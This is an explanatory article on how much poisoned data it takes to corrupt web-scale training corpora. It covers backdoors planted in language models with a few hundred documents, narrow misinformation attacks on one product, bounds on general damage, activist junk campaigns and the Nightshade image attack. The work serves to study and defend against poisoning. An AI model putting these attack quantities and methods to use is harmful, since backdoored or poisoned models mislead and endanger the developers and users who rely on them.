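# How much data it takes to poison a web-scale training corpus

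## How data poisoning works and how its size is measured

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone plants text or images in a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker wants. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are a natural target because developers train them mostly on text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. The amount of data an attacker must plant depends on the attacker's goal, and researchers have disagreed about which unit to measure it in.

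### From web page to training data

A language model predicts text one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. In English, four tokens make roughly three words. Developers build a model in stages, and the first stage, pretraining, usually takes most of the computing power. During pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers inside it) to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of programming. Nobody labels the text as true or false, and the algorithm makes the same kind of adjustment for a page of nonsense as for an encyclopedia article, which makes poisoning possible.

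The usual yardstick for prediction is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n tokens that actually occurred, then

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n ).

Higher perplexity is worse. A perplexity of 20 means that the model did about as badly as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely candidates for each token. Researchers can measure a model's perplexity on clean text to find out whether poison has made it worse in general. For instance, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) plots the ratio between a poisoned model's perplexity and a clean model's on the same clean data.

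The web text is divided into documents, each usually the text of one web page with the menus and markup removed. A scientific paper or a file of code also counts as a document. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots that has been running since 2007. Its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages, or 371 tebibytes of uncompressed content.

Most of what a crawler collects never reaches a model. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the cuts for an unusually well-documented language model. Its developers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. Automatic filters removed spam, repetitive text, documents of odd length and text in languages other than English, leaving 38.8 billion. Removing exact and near copies cut the web pool to 9.7 billion. The developers then added scientific papers, code and mathematics, chose how much of each source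 to use, and ended with a training mix of 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents, or about 1,500 tokens per document.

The running example will be FineWeb, a larger public corpus of 15 trillion tokens, which Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots and described in *The FineWeb Datasets*. It has since grown to more than 18.5 trillion tokens, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 85,000 years to read 15 trillion tokens. Developers therefore write filters, read only samples of what the filters keep, and train on the rest unread.

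A pretrained model continues text and does little else on request. Post-training, which includes later stages such as instruction tuning and safety training, turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some of them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes this process for the Chinese model family of the same name. The developers first trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, using selected examples and then reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet a set criterion. They then trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists do. Anything an attacker plants during pretraining has to survive post-training to affect a user.

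### What the attacker can and cannot do

Security researchers call their assumptions about the attacker a threat model. The one that matters for web-scale corpora requires little of the attacker. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) assumes a fairly unskilled attacker with little money who can change what a small number of web addresses serve. The attacker has no inside knowledge, and everyone who compiles the dataset behaves honestly.

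The attacker therefore controls only some text on the web. The developer decides which crawls to use, what the filters remove, how often the model trains on a given document, how large the model is and what post-training follows. The attacker also has to act early. Olmo 3 came out late in 2025, but its web data stops at the end of 2024.

Most experiments start with the poison already in the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can alter a fixed number of training examples at will, and measures their effect on the model. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the poison, but it leaves out how a web page gets into the corpus. Carlini and colleagues made the same criticism of a vast literature in 2023, when they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.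 The omission matters for every number that follows, because a poisoned document counts only if the model trains on it, and an attacker may have to plant many more pages than that. Each page has only some chance of passing the crawl and the filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that chance for one route.

### Three things an attacker might want

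General damage, which the technical literature calls "indiscriminate" poisoning, is an attempt to make a model worse on ordinary inputs of every kind. For example, someone who resents chatbots might fill many web pages with scrambled sentences, hoping that next year's models will write worse emails, translations and recipes.

An attacker might have a narrower goal. For example, a kettle manufacturer might want assistants to describe a rival's kettle as a fire hazard, but still write good emails and recommend other kettles. The rival's kettle is the target attribute, meaning the specific concept, entity, group or phrase that the attacker wants the model to treat differently. Honest reviews of the kettle are the competing clean data, because they push the model the other way. If the attack works, any user who asks about the kettle gets the false claim, without having to do anything special.

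The third goal is a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. For example, a shop's customer-service assistant might answer well for months, then reply with gibberish when a prankster types the trigger, an odd string of characters that no customer would ever use. Souly and colleagues also require the model to behave normally whenever the trigger is absent, a condition that the other two goals lack. That makes a backdoor hard to find, because an ordinary test of the model will almost never include the right string. Researchers have also planted triggers with more serious effects, including making a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

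The last two goals can overlap, since an attacker could use a common word as a trigger, or pick an attribute so obscure that hardly anybody has written about it. The clear cases differ in how much clean text affects the same behaviour. Scrambled sentences have to outweigh good prose across the whole corpus, and false claims about a kettle have to outweigh the accurate pages about that kettle, but a made-up trigger string may not appear in any clean text.

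### Poison rate and poison count

The size of an attack can be stated as a count or a rate. The poison count, m, is the number of poisoned documents the model trains on. The poison rate, m/N, is the fraction of the corpus's N documents that the attacker supplied. The rate can also be measured in tokens, as poisoned tokens divided by total tokens.

A poisoning rate is hard to interpret unless it specifies whether it is a share of documents or of tokens. In the pool of text behind Olmo 3, Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks account for 0.067% of the documents but only 0.04% of the tokens, because their articles are shorter than the average document. The gap would be much wider for poison in the form of brief comments. Token counts also vary somewhat because each developer's software splits words differently. The training data of *Motif 3* (2026) come to 12.5 trillion tokens by the developer's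 own method and more than 15 trillion by the other methods the developer tried. This affects a rate less than a raw total, because the counts of poisoned tokens and of all tokens rise or fall together.

In a large corpus, even a low poison rate can mean a large count of poisoned documents. The poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens. In the example corpus of 15 trillion tokens, a poison rate of 0.1% of tokens is 15 billion tokens, or about 9 million such documents, which is more than Wikipedia and Wikibooks contribute to the Olmo 3 pool. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters with only 250 documents. That many documents come to 420,000 tokens, or about 0.000003% of the example corpus, so the attack at 0.1% is about 36,000 times as large.

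Current corpora can be larger than the 15 trillion tokens in the example. The developers of DeepSeek-V4 trained the smaller of their two models on 32 trillion tokens and the larger, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 33 trillion. A year earlier, *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gave more than 30 trillion tokens for the first stage of pretraining and about 5 trillion for the second. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI training, puts the largest language datasets in the tens of trillions of words. Fifteen trillion tokens is therefore a realistic size for a corpus in 2026, though not the largest. The table repeats the calculation for corpora ranging from small experimental ones to one of the largest that a developer has disclosed.

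| Corpus | Size in tokens | Documents needed for 0.1% of tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model of Souly and colleagues (600 million parameters) | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| Their largest model (13 billion parameters) | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| Example corpus | 15 trillion | about 8.9 million | 0.0000028% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | about 19.6 million | 0.0000013% |

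All documents in the table have 1,680 tokens. Souly and colleagues tested 250 documents at the first two sizes. The last two rows are only calculations, so they are not evidence that the attack would work at those sizes.

Outsiders can usually find N for an open model. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 open releases and found that 37 disclosed the size of their pretraining data. Only three gave a breakdown by subject domain that met the audit's criteria, and none met the criterion for outside access to the data. So an outsider can often calculate 0.1% of a corpus, but seldom the number of honest pages it contains about one particular kettle, which is the number that matters for the second of the three goals.

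### Why a percentage was the usual assumption

Before late 2025, studies of pretraining poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which that share was 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues cite other attacks that succeeded at rates as low as 0.001%, which would still be about 89,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each in the example corpus.

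If an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the corpus, a larger corpus requires more poison. Developers generally enlarge the corpus when they enlarge a model, so attacks on the largest models looked impractical under this assumption. Under a well-known rule from 2022, named after a model called Chinchilla, a developer with a fixed computing budget does best with about 20 training tokens per parameter. A model trained to that rule is called Chinchilla-optimal. A model with 13 billion parameters would need 260 billion tokens, and the example corpus would suit one with 750 billion parameters. Many developers now use far more data than the rule recommends, which further dilutes a given amount of poison. The smaller DeepSeek-V4 model, for example, has 284 billion parameters and more than 110 training tokens for each.

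That view is now in dispute. If a backdoor requires a minimum fraction r of a corpus of N documents to be poisoned, the attacker must supply r × N documents, so the task grows with the corpus. If it requires only a minimum number of poisoned documents, that number stays the same as the corpus grows, and the attacker has more places to plant them. Souly and colleagues argue that the requirement is a minimum number.

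The earlier experiments could not show whether an attack's success depends on the proportion of poisoned data or the number of poisoned documents. As Souly and colleagues observe, Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, and when corpus size is fixed, the proportion determines the number. Their result showed that 0.1% was enough on that corpus, but not whether a corpus ten times as large would have needed ten times as much poison. To separate the two, an experimenter has to vary the amounts of clean data and poison independently, or at least report both the proportion and the number. Some newer papers, such as *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), report both, in this case for runs on corpora of 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens.

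The answer for backdoors may not apply to the other two goals. An attacker who wants to cause general damage must outweigh the entire corpus, so the view that the poisoned percentage matters is much more plausible in that case.

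## Why general damage takes poison in proportion to the corpus

The claim that general damage takes poison in proportion to the corpus is easiest to prove for a classifier, a model that gives each input one label from a fixed set. A spam filter, for example, labels each message spam or not spam. The minimum amount of poison needed to damage a classifier can be calculated in a few lines of arithmetic. Language models are harder to reason about, and the evidence for them comes mostly from experiments on small models.

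### A bound from counting mistakes

Suppose some rule labels every honest message correctly and the training algorithm can choose it. The algorithm picks whichever rule makes the fewest mistakes on the training set. An attacker supplies a fraction η of that set's N examples.

The perfect rule makes no mistakes on the honest examples. At worst it gets every poisoned example wrong, so it makes at most ηN mistakes. The algorithm will prefer another rule only if that rule makes no more mistakes than this in total. Let e be the chosen rule's error rate on the honest examples, of which there are (1 − η)N. Then

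(1 − η) e ≤ η,

and rearranging gives the lowest poison rate that can force an error rate of e:

η ≥ e / (1 + e).

To force an error rate of 5%, the attacker must add at least 5 poisoned examples for every 100 honest ones, which makes 4.8% of the training set poisoned (5 out of 105). In the example corpus of 15 trillion tokens, that share is about 714 billion tokens, or about 425 million documents at 1,680 tokens each. That is 1.7 million times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used for a backdoor.

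An attacker who aims for a lower error rate needs proportionally less poison, but forcing an error rate of 1% still takes 149 billion tokens, or about 88 million documents. If the developer doubles the corpus, all these token and document counts double too.

### Why a cleverer training method does not help

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that no algorithm can reliably recognise the poison, even one more sophisticated than picking the rule with the fewest mistakes. Their adversary controls a fixed fraction of the examples, knows the correct rule and the learning algorithm's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. Under very weak conditions on the task, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below e once that fraction reaches e/(1 + e). *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* restates the result and points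 out that more data does not help.

In a simplified version of the proof, two spam rules, A and B, disagree on 5 of every 100 honest messages. For every 100 honest messages, the attacker adds 5 more of the disputed kind, labelled according to whichever rule is wrong. Whether A or B is correct, the algorithm receives 95 undisputed messages, 5 disputed ones that support A and 5 that support B, with nothing to show which five are honest. Whichever rule it picks, it will mislabel 5% of honest messages in one of the two cases. A larger training set with the same proportion of poison doesn't help, because the mixture is the same.

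Kearns and Li also proved that, given enough data, an algorithm that comes close to making the fewest possible mistakes keeps its error below e as long as the poison rate is under e/4. For an error rate of 5%, the poison rate that becomes dangerous is therefore somewhere between 1.25% and 4.8% of the examples. That range spans a factor of about four, which is small compared with the gap between 425 million documents and 250.

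These results describe the worst case, in which the attacker chooses every poisoned example to support the same wrong rule. Random label errors do much less damage because they largely cancel out. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) restates the classical result that many algorithms can still learn to high accuracy when chance alone decides which labels are wrong, at any error rate safely below one half.

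Real classifiers can also do worse than the bound suggests. Finding the rule with the fewest mistakes is usually too hard to compute, so practical algorithms minimise a smoother penalty that grows as a prediction gets further from the right answer. A single extreme example can then affect the result more than several ordinary ones. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang made a version of the counting argument in a footnote to *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), and it too relies on counting mistakes. The paper is mainly about attacks that succeed even when the defender screens the training data for suspicious examples. Lu, Kamath and Yu later studied general damage in neural networks in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) and *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). The second paper covers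 attacks that steer training towards a bad model chosen in advance.

### What does not carry over to language models

No rule can always predict the next token, because many words can sensibly follow a phrase such as "the kettle is". Even an ideal model would therefore often give the actual next token a modest probability. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, rather than by counting mistakes, and that penalty has no upper limit.

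The most important difference is probably that the spam proof depends on poisoned and honest examples contradicting each other about the same inputs, whereas scrambled text on the web need not contradict anything. Most of the text on a page of gibberish follows other gibberish, so a large enough model can learn to continue scrambled text with more of the same and good prose with good prose. The poison then uses up some of the model's capacity and training time without teaching it anything false about ordinary English. An attacker who relies on such text might need more of it than the bound suggests.

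The figure of 714 billion tokens is therefore an indication of scale, not a prediction for any real model. But an attacker who wants to damage behaviour everywhere still has to compete with clean data everywhere. If the attacker cares about only one attribute, the same arithmetic applies to the much smaller body of text about that attribute.

### General damage in small language models

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan measured the damage directly by training small Olmo-style language models with between 135 million and 1.29 billion parameters. The smallest model trained for 8.7 billion tokens and the largest for 39.9 billion, which is under 0.3% of the example corpus. Each poisoned model had a clean counterpart with the same architecture, number of training tokens and training schedule.

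The clean text came from C4, a collection of filtered web pages. The researchers kept all of it and inserted poisoned sequences at random points between documents until the poison reached a chosen share of tokens. Because they were studying overall quality, they used higher poison rates than backdoor experiments usually do. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used 0.1% in their backdoor experiment.

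They tried two kinds of poison. One paired a user's message with a reply of random characters, and the other paired it with a French translation of the opening of an English document. In both cases the user's message contained the same unusual string, as it would in a backdoor attack. The researchers then ignored the backdoor and measured perplexity on clean text that neither model had seen. Their measure of damage was

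Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1,

so Δ = 0.02 means that poison raised perplexity by 2%.

The fixed string is a weakness for studying junk in general because it makes the poison easy for the model to distinguish from ordinary text. Any damage that remains has spread to ordinary text despite this marker. Junk without a marker could do more harm per token, though these runs don't measure how much more.

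Across the poison rates they tested, the damage roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C εᵃ,

where ε is the poison rate by tokens and C and a are fitted constants. The exponent a determines how quickly the damage fades as the poison thins out. In the smaller models it started near 1 and fell as training continued. In the larger ones it also started near 1, but then rose. By the end of training, both the exponent and the constant were higher in larger models.

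An exponent above 1 puts the attacker at a disadvantage, because cutting the poison rate tenfold then reduces the damage by more than a factor of ten. But the constant rises with model size, which makes larger models more sensitive at a given rate. Which effect is larger depends on the rate, and a power law measured on models of about a billion parameters is not enough to determine this for models hundreds of times larger.

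If the same law held in a corpus ten times larger, the same number of poisoned documents would give a tenth of the poison rate and do less damage. The attacker would have to plant ten times as many documents to do the same damage as before. Halder and colleagues did not test a fixed number of poisoned documents in a growing corpus, so for language models the proportional rule is an inference from the fitted curve.

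### Why a smooth loss would give an exponent of 2

The fitted exponents surprised the researchers because a standard argument predicts exactly 2. The argument is about the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce (perplexity is its exponential). It starts with a model that has a single parameter θ and a clean loss of ½hθ², where h measures how steeply the loss curves upward on either side of its minimum at θ = 0.

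Now add a little poison, which pushes the parameter in one direction with strength g. For a small poison rate ε, the training loss becomes roughly

½hθ² − εgθ.

The lowest point of this new curve is at θ = εg/h, so the poison has moved the parameter by a distance proportional to ε. But the clean loss is nearly flat around its minimum and rises with the square of the distance. At the new position it has gone up by

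ε²g² / (2h).

A tenth of the poison therefore does a hundredth of the damage. Halder and colleagues proved the same result for models with any number of parameters, provided that the losses are smooth and training reaches a proper minimum of the clean loss. Under those conditions, the exponent relating damage to poison must be a whole number, and it is normally 2.

An exponent of 1 is also easy to explain. If training stops before the clean loss reaches its minimum, the loss still has a slope, so a small shift in the model's weights changes the loss in proportion to the size of the shift. Neither explanation gives a fractional exponent.

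### How rare examples change the exponent

To get a fractional exponent, Halder and colleagues turned to heavy-tailed data, in which a few rare examples carry a large share of the information. Their simplified model, which they could solve exactly, is a linear regression in which each example bears on only one feature. The sizes of the examples follow a power law: the probability that an example is more than t times the minimum size is t to the power −q. With q = 2, one example in a hundred is more than ten times the minimum size.

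The regression limits how much influence any one example can have. Call the limit τ. A low limit throws away information from the rare, large examples, which leaves an error proportional to τ to the power −(q − 1). A high limit keeps that information but lets each poisoned example pull harder, which adds an error proportional to ετ. The best compromise makes the two errors about equal, and that happens when τ is proportional to ε to the power −1/q. Both errors are then proportional to ε to the power 1 − 1/q. Since the loss grows with the square of the error, the exponent for the damage is

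a = 2 − 2/q.

The exponent is 1 when q = 2 and 1.5 when q = 4. As q grows, extreme examples become rarer and the exponent rises back towards 2. The smooth argument fails here because the best limit depends on the poison rate and grows without bound as the rate approaches zero.

That formula assumes plenty of clean examples for every feature. If each feature has only a handful, a single poisoned example can overwhelm them. The poison rate then determines how many features the attacker damages, and the damage to each is severe. The exponent becomes q/(q + 2), which is only 0.5 when q = 2. Simulations of the simplified model matched both formulas.

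| Exponent a | Conditions that produce it | Reduction in damage when the poison rate falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Heavy-tailed data with q = 2, few clean examples per feature | 3.2 times |
| 1 | Heavy-tailed data with q = 2, many clean examples per feature; or training stopped on a slope | 10 times |
| 1.5 | Heavy-tailed data with q = 4, many clean examples per feature | 32 times |
| 2 | Smooth loss, training ends at the clean minimum | 100 times |

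The connection to language models is more speculative. Halder and colleagues propose that training time acts as the limit τ. A short run fits the model along directions in which the loss curves steeply and changes it little along the nearly flat ones. A longer run learns more of the remaining clean signal, but it also lets the poison push the model along those flat directions, where a small push moves it a long way.

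They found some evidence for this. In a model with 168 million parameters, trained on 3 billion tokens, the flat directions followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.33. With that number and the neutral values they suggest for everything else, their formula gives a predicted damage exponent of about 1.14. The derivation also assumes that the clean signal and the poison's influence each follow a power law, and that training lasted about as long as it takes for the two effects to balance. The researchers say these hypotheses have yet to be established. The power law in the perplexity measurements would hold even if the explanation turned out to be wrong.

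Halder and colleagues also warn against extending the curve to very small poison rates. They expect it to hold only while the poison rate is above roughly the ratio of the model's effective parameters to its effective training examples. Below that, the few-examples case could apply instead, and damage would usually fade more slowly than the fitted curve implies. An attack with 250 documents in the example corpus is far outside the range tested in these runs, so the curve can't be used to predict its effect.

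### Campaigns to feed junk to AI crawlers

Some activists are trying to cause general damage. In January 2026, Futurism reported the launch of Poison Fountain, a project that aims to sabotage AI models by getting companies' web crawlers to collect bad training data. An anonymous source told The Register, a technology news site, that the project's members work for large American AI companies. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* reports that the project asks website owners to link to its material. The material is meant to look normal but contain mistakes, such as logic errors in computer code.

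Poison Fountain's organisers claim that a relatively small amount of bad data can spoil a model. 24sata's *‘Otrovat ćemo vam modele’*, a Croatian news report on the project, links this claim to backdoor research by Souly and colleagues, which the AI company Anthropic published in October 2025. But that research offers little support for the project's aim of making models worse at everything, because a backdoor leaves a model's ordinary behaviour intact. General damage requires poison in proportion to the whole corpus, and by the counting argument, a 5% error rate would take hundreds of millions of documents.

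A server can generate text endlessly, so producing that much poison would be easier than getting it into a training corpus. According to an unconfirmed figure in AI Minor News Flash's *Feed the AI Some Poison!* (2026), the project's Reddit community aims to supply a terabyte of poison a day by the end of 2026. At about four bytes per token, a terabyte is 250 billion tokens, so three days' output would exceed the 714 billion tokens in the calculation. But the text can't affect a model until a crawler collects it and a developer trains on it. The necessary 425 million documents would equal about a fifth of the pages in Common Crawl's October 2026 crawl, and they would still have to get past filters designed to remove junk.

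Faulty code is an odd choice for causing general damage, because most of the tokens in a program with one subtle bug are correct and a model that trains on it mostly learns ordinary programming. Such code might teach bad habits in a narrow area, but honest programmers have already published plenty of buggy code.

Recruiting many supporters does not close the gap either. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported in August that a Reddit group devoted to data poisoning had gained 46,000 followers since January. Each follower would still have to get about 9,200 documents into the final corpus. According to the article, coordinated misinformation groups once got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. An AI search tool can pick up a false claim from a page it retrieves while answering, so a handful of posts may be enough,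 without any retraining.

Some people who set traps for crawlers don't expect to ruin a model. Nepenthes, an earlier program, traps crawlers in a maze of useless pages. Its creator told Ars Technica in *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* that he wanted to fight back "even if it's not successful".

The Pravda network, a large group of websites that publishes Russian propaganda, is an example of sustained mass publishing. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) counted roughly 40,000 of its English-language items in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 articles a year earlier. If every item had 1,680 tokens and reached the example corpus, they would make up about 0.00045% of its tokens. A campaign of general damage would need more than 10,000 times as many items. DFRLab still expects the network's items to skew what models say about subjects that matter to Russian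 foreign policy, especially in languages with less training text.

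## Why a narrow target needs less poison

A poisoning campaign far too small to damage a model overall can still supply much of the training text on one subject. For example, an attacker who only wants to discredit a rival's kettle competes mainly with the honest pages about that kettle.

### The share within the attribute

Suppose a corpus contains n honest documents about the kettle, and the attacker gets m documents into it that call the kettle a fire hazard. The share within the attribute is

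ρ = m / (m + n).

The size of the whole corpus does not appear in this formula. Under simple assumptions, ρ is also the probability that the trained model will repeat the false claim. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the poisoned answer when the kettle comes up. Training minimises the total penalty

−m ln q − n ln(1 − q),

which is lowest where m/q = n/(1 − q). Solving for q gives m/(m + n), so the model reproduces the mixture in its training data.

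If a corpus contains 10,000 honest documents about the kettle, adding 1,000 poisoned ones gives the attacker 9% of the documents about it. Adding 10,000 gives the attacker 50%, and adding 90,000 gives 90%. At 1,680 tokens each, 10,000 documents make up about 0.0001% of the tokens in the example corpus of 15 trillion. By the counting argument for classifiers, a 5% error rate on everything would take about 425 million poisoned documents. The same e/(1 + e) bound applies within the attribute, so to make a classifier wrong about every honest example concerning the kettle (e = 1), the attacker must supply half of the examples that concern it.

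The calculation assumes that the model can distinguish the attribute from everything else. If the model treats all electric kettles alike, accurate pages about other brands also offset the poisoned ones, and the model applies the false claim to those brands too.

It also assumes that all examples count equally, which is unlikely. A page that gives the kettle's price and colour does little to contradict a claim about fires, so the effective n may be much smaller than the number of pages that mention the kettle. The developer may also train several times on sources it considers good, giving those pages extra weight.

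Even for a narrow target, the number of poisoned documents needed grows in proportion to the corpus. If the developer doubles the corpus by adding more web pages of the same kind, n doubles, and the attacker needs twice as many documents to keep the same share. For a common subject, n is already large. An attribute that appears in one document in a thousand would appear in almost 9 million documents in the example corpus, and the attacker would need almost 9 million poisoned documents to match them.

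### Poisoning one group of inputs

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested narrow attacks meant to make a classifier fail on one group of similar inputs and work normally on all others. The attacker can add training examples but cannot see or change the developer's own, and has a separate set of similar data.

In the main experiments, the researchers sorted this separate data into 100 clusters of similar examples, then added examples from one cluster to the training set with a wrong label. The number of poisoned examples was half, equal to or twice the number of clean examples in the cluster, so ρ was 33%, 50% or 67%. The table shows the average rise in error rate, in percentage points, on new inputs from the five worst-hit clusters. The last column gives the rise on inputs outside the target cluster.

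| Task | ρ = 33% | ρ = 50% | ρ = 67% | Other inputs, at ρ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 | 1.3 |
| Gender from photographs of faces (UTKFace) | 24.4 | 38.5 | 43.2 | 2.9 |
| Positive or negative film reviews (IMDB) | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 | 0.5 |
| Income from demographic data (UCI Adult) | 19.1 | 34.3 | 36.7 | 1.4 |

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples meant about 180 poisoned images, or 0.7% of the training set. They raised the error rate on the target clusters by more than 60 percentage points and hardly changed it on other images. An attacker who wanted the same error rate on every kind of photograph would have to poison a far larger share of the data.

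The damage depends only loosely on the poisoned share of the attribute's examples. If the classifiers had simply taken a majority vote within each cluster, there would have been no damage at 33% and complete failure at 67%. Instead, the damage began before the poison reached a majority and stayed well short of complete failure. The likely reason is that the clusters had blurred edges, so the classifiers also drew on examples from neighbouring clusters.

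The table also shows the attack at its most effective, because it covers only the worst-hit clusters. For film reviews, the researchers tested only some of the 100 clusters because running times were long. An attacker who must target one particular group may have much less success. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that groups in the income data differed widely in how vulnerable they were, even to attacks stronger than relabelling.

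The attacker's knowledge of the model also mattered. When Jagielski and colleagues chose the CIFAR-10 clusters using a different kind of neural network from the one under attack, the damage to the five worst-hit clusters fell to about 16 points. It was about the same at all three poison levels, so adding more poison did not make up for a poor guess about how the model groups its inputs.

They also proved that a classifier cannot resist this attack if it decides each group's label only from the training labels within that group. As with the two spam rules, such a classifier cannot tell honest labels from poisoned ones once the attacker has added a mislabelled copy of every honest example in a group. In a training set of N examples with k groups, the smallest group holds at most N/k examples, so N/k poisoned examples are always enough to attack at least one group. Far fewer can be enough if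 the groups are unequal. In a set of 1,000 examples where the rarest group makes up 1% of the data source, 20 poisoned examples are enough with a probability above 99%.

The theorem concerns the smallest group, which the attacker may not care about. It also rules out only automatic defences, so a developer could still notice the damage by using a small set of human-checked examples that includes some from the target group.

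Automatic defences can increase the damage when poisoned examples outnumber clean ones in a group. One common defence trains a model, discards the examples it fits worst and trains again. Jagielski and colleagues show this failing on an artificial dataset with three groups of 20 clean examples, plus 30 poisoned examples aimed at one group. The first model fit the poisoned examples better than that group's clean ones, so the defence discarded the clean ones as outliers. On the face photographs, the same defence removed nearly all the damage in one cluster but slightly increased it in another.

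### Poisoning one concept in an image generator

The best-known attack on a narrow target works on text-to-image models, which learn from captioned pictures to draw what a user describes. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) designed *Nightshade* to make such a model draw the wrong thing for one concept, such as a cat whenever a user asks for a dog. They built it for artists and companies who want to discourage developers from training on their pictures without permission. People downloaded it 250,000 times in the five days after its release.

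The attack works because even familiar concepts make up little of the training data. Shan and colleagues counted nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of 600 million captioned images. More than 92% of the nouns each appeared with fewer than 240,000 images, or 0.04% of the total. "Dragon" appeared with 0.049%. In their abstract, they put the usual number of images per concept in the thousands, which fits the smaller dataset in their experiments better than it fits LAION-Aesthetic.

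The clean data that competes with the poison can include images of related concepts, since a picture of a puppy also teaches a model something about dogs. When the researchers included closely related words, the share of images for "night" rose from 0.22% to 1.69%, or about 10 million images. In a test of 15 concepts, this wider count predicted the attack's success much better than the count for the word alone. The n in the formula should therefore include examples of related concepts.

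The first experiment used plain mislabelling, pairing pictures of one thing with captions for another. The researchers trained a model from scratch on a million captioned images, with an average of 2,260 related clean images for each target concept. An automatic classifier judged that the model drew the wrong thing 77% of the time after 500 mislabelled images were added, and 92% of the time after 1,000. Human judges gave slightly higher figures.

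The simple mixture formula predicts a much smaller effect than the one measured. The poisoned share within the attribute was only 18% in the first case and 31% in the second. To produce the measured results, each poisoned image would have to count as much as about 15 clean ones in the first case and 26 in the second. Shan and colleagues attribute this to ordinary pictures varying so much in caption and composition that their effects on the model partly cancel out, whereas the poisoned images all push it in the same direction.

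Nightshade increases this advantage. Its images look like normal pictures of the target concept, but small changes make the model register something else. The researchers varied the number of related clean images and measured how many Nightshade images were needed for a 90% success rate. That number rose linearly with the amount of related clean data and averaged 2% of it. This is the most direct evidence that the number of poisoned images a narrow attack needs depends on the amount of competing clean data. Poisoned and clean images can also differ greatly in influence, since one Nightshade image counted about as much as 450 clean ones by the same calculation.

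Nobody has tested the 2% rate by training on all of LAION-Aesthetic. If it held, a concept with 240,000 related images would need 4,800 poisoned ones, and "night" would need about 200,000.

### What fewer than 100 images achieved

Nightshade's best-known result is that fewer than 100 poisoned images can corrupt how Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator, depicts a concept. In that experiment, the researchers further trained the finished model on 100,000 new image-caption pairs (an appendix gives 50,000) plus the poison.

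The pretrained models in the experiment had already learned each concept from an average of 986,000 related images. If related images were equally common in the new data, an update of 100,000 pairs would contain only about 160 of them, so 100 poisoned images would make up 38% of the new data on the concept. The experiment shows that a small update can overwrite what a model learned from a much larger dataset. But 100 poisoned images might not be enough if the model trained on them and the 986,000 in a single run, where the 2% rule suggests an attacker would need about 20,000.

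Developers update image models this way, so the threat is realistic. In an older version of Stable Diffusion poisoned with 500 images, the attack still worked 84% of the time after training on another 200,000 clean images.

The attacker also has to guess which model the developer will use, because Nightshade's changes to an image depend on how a particular model represents pictures. When the attacker prepared 200 poisoned images on a different model from the one under attack, success rates were between 72% and 90%.

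### How the damage spreads

Poisoning "dog" also damaged "puppy" and "husky". To measure how far the damage spread, Shan and colleagues placed about 2,000 concepts in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together. They then checked how often the poisoned Stable Diffusion XL generated the wrong image for each concept.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Number of concepts | Wrong with 100 poisoned images | Wrong with 200 | Wrong with 300 |
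|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| More than 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

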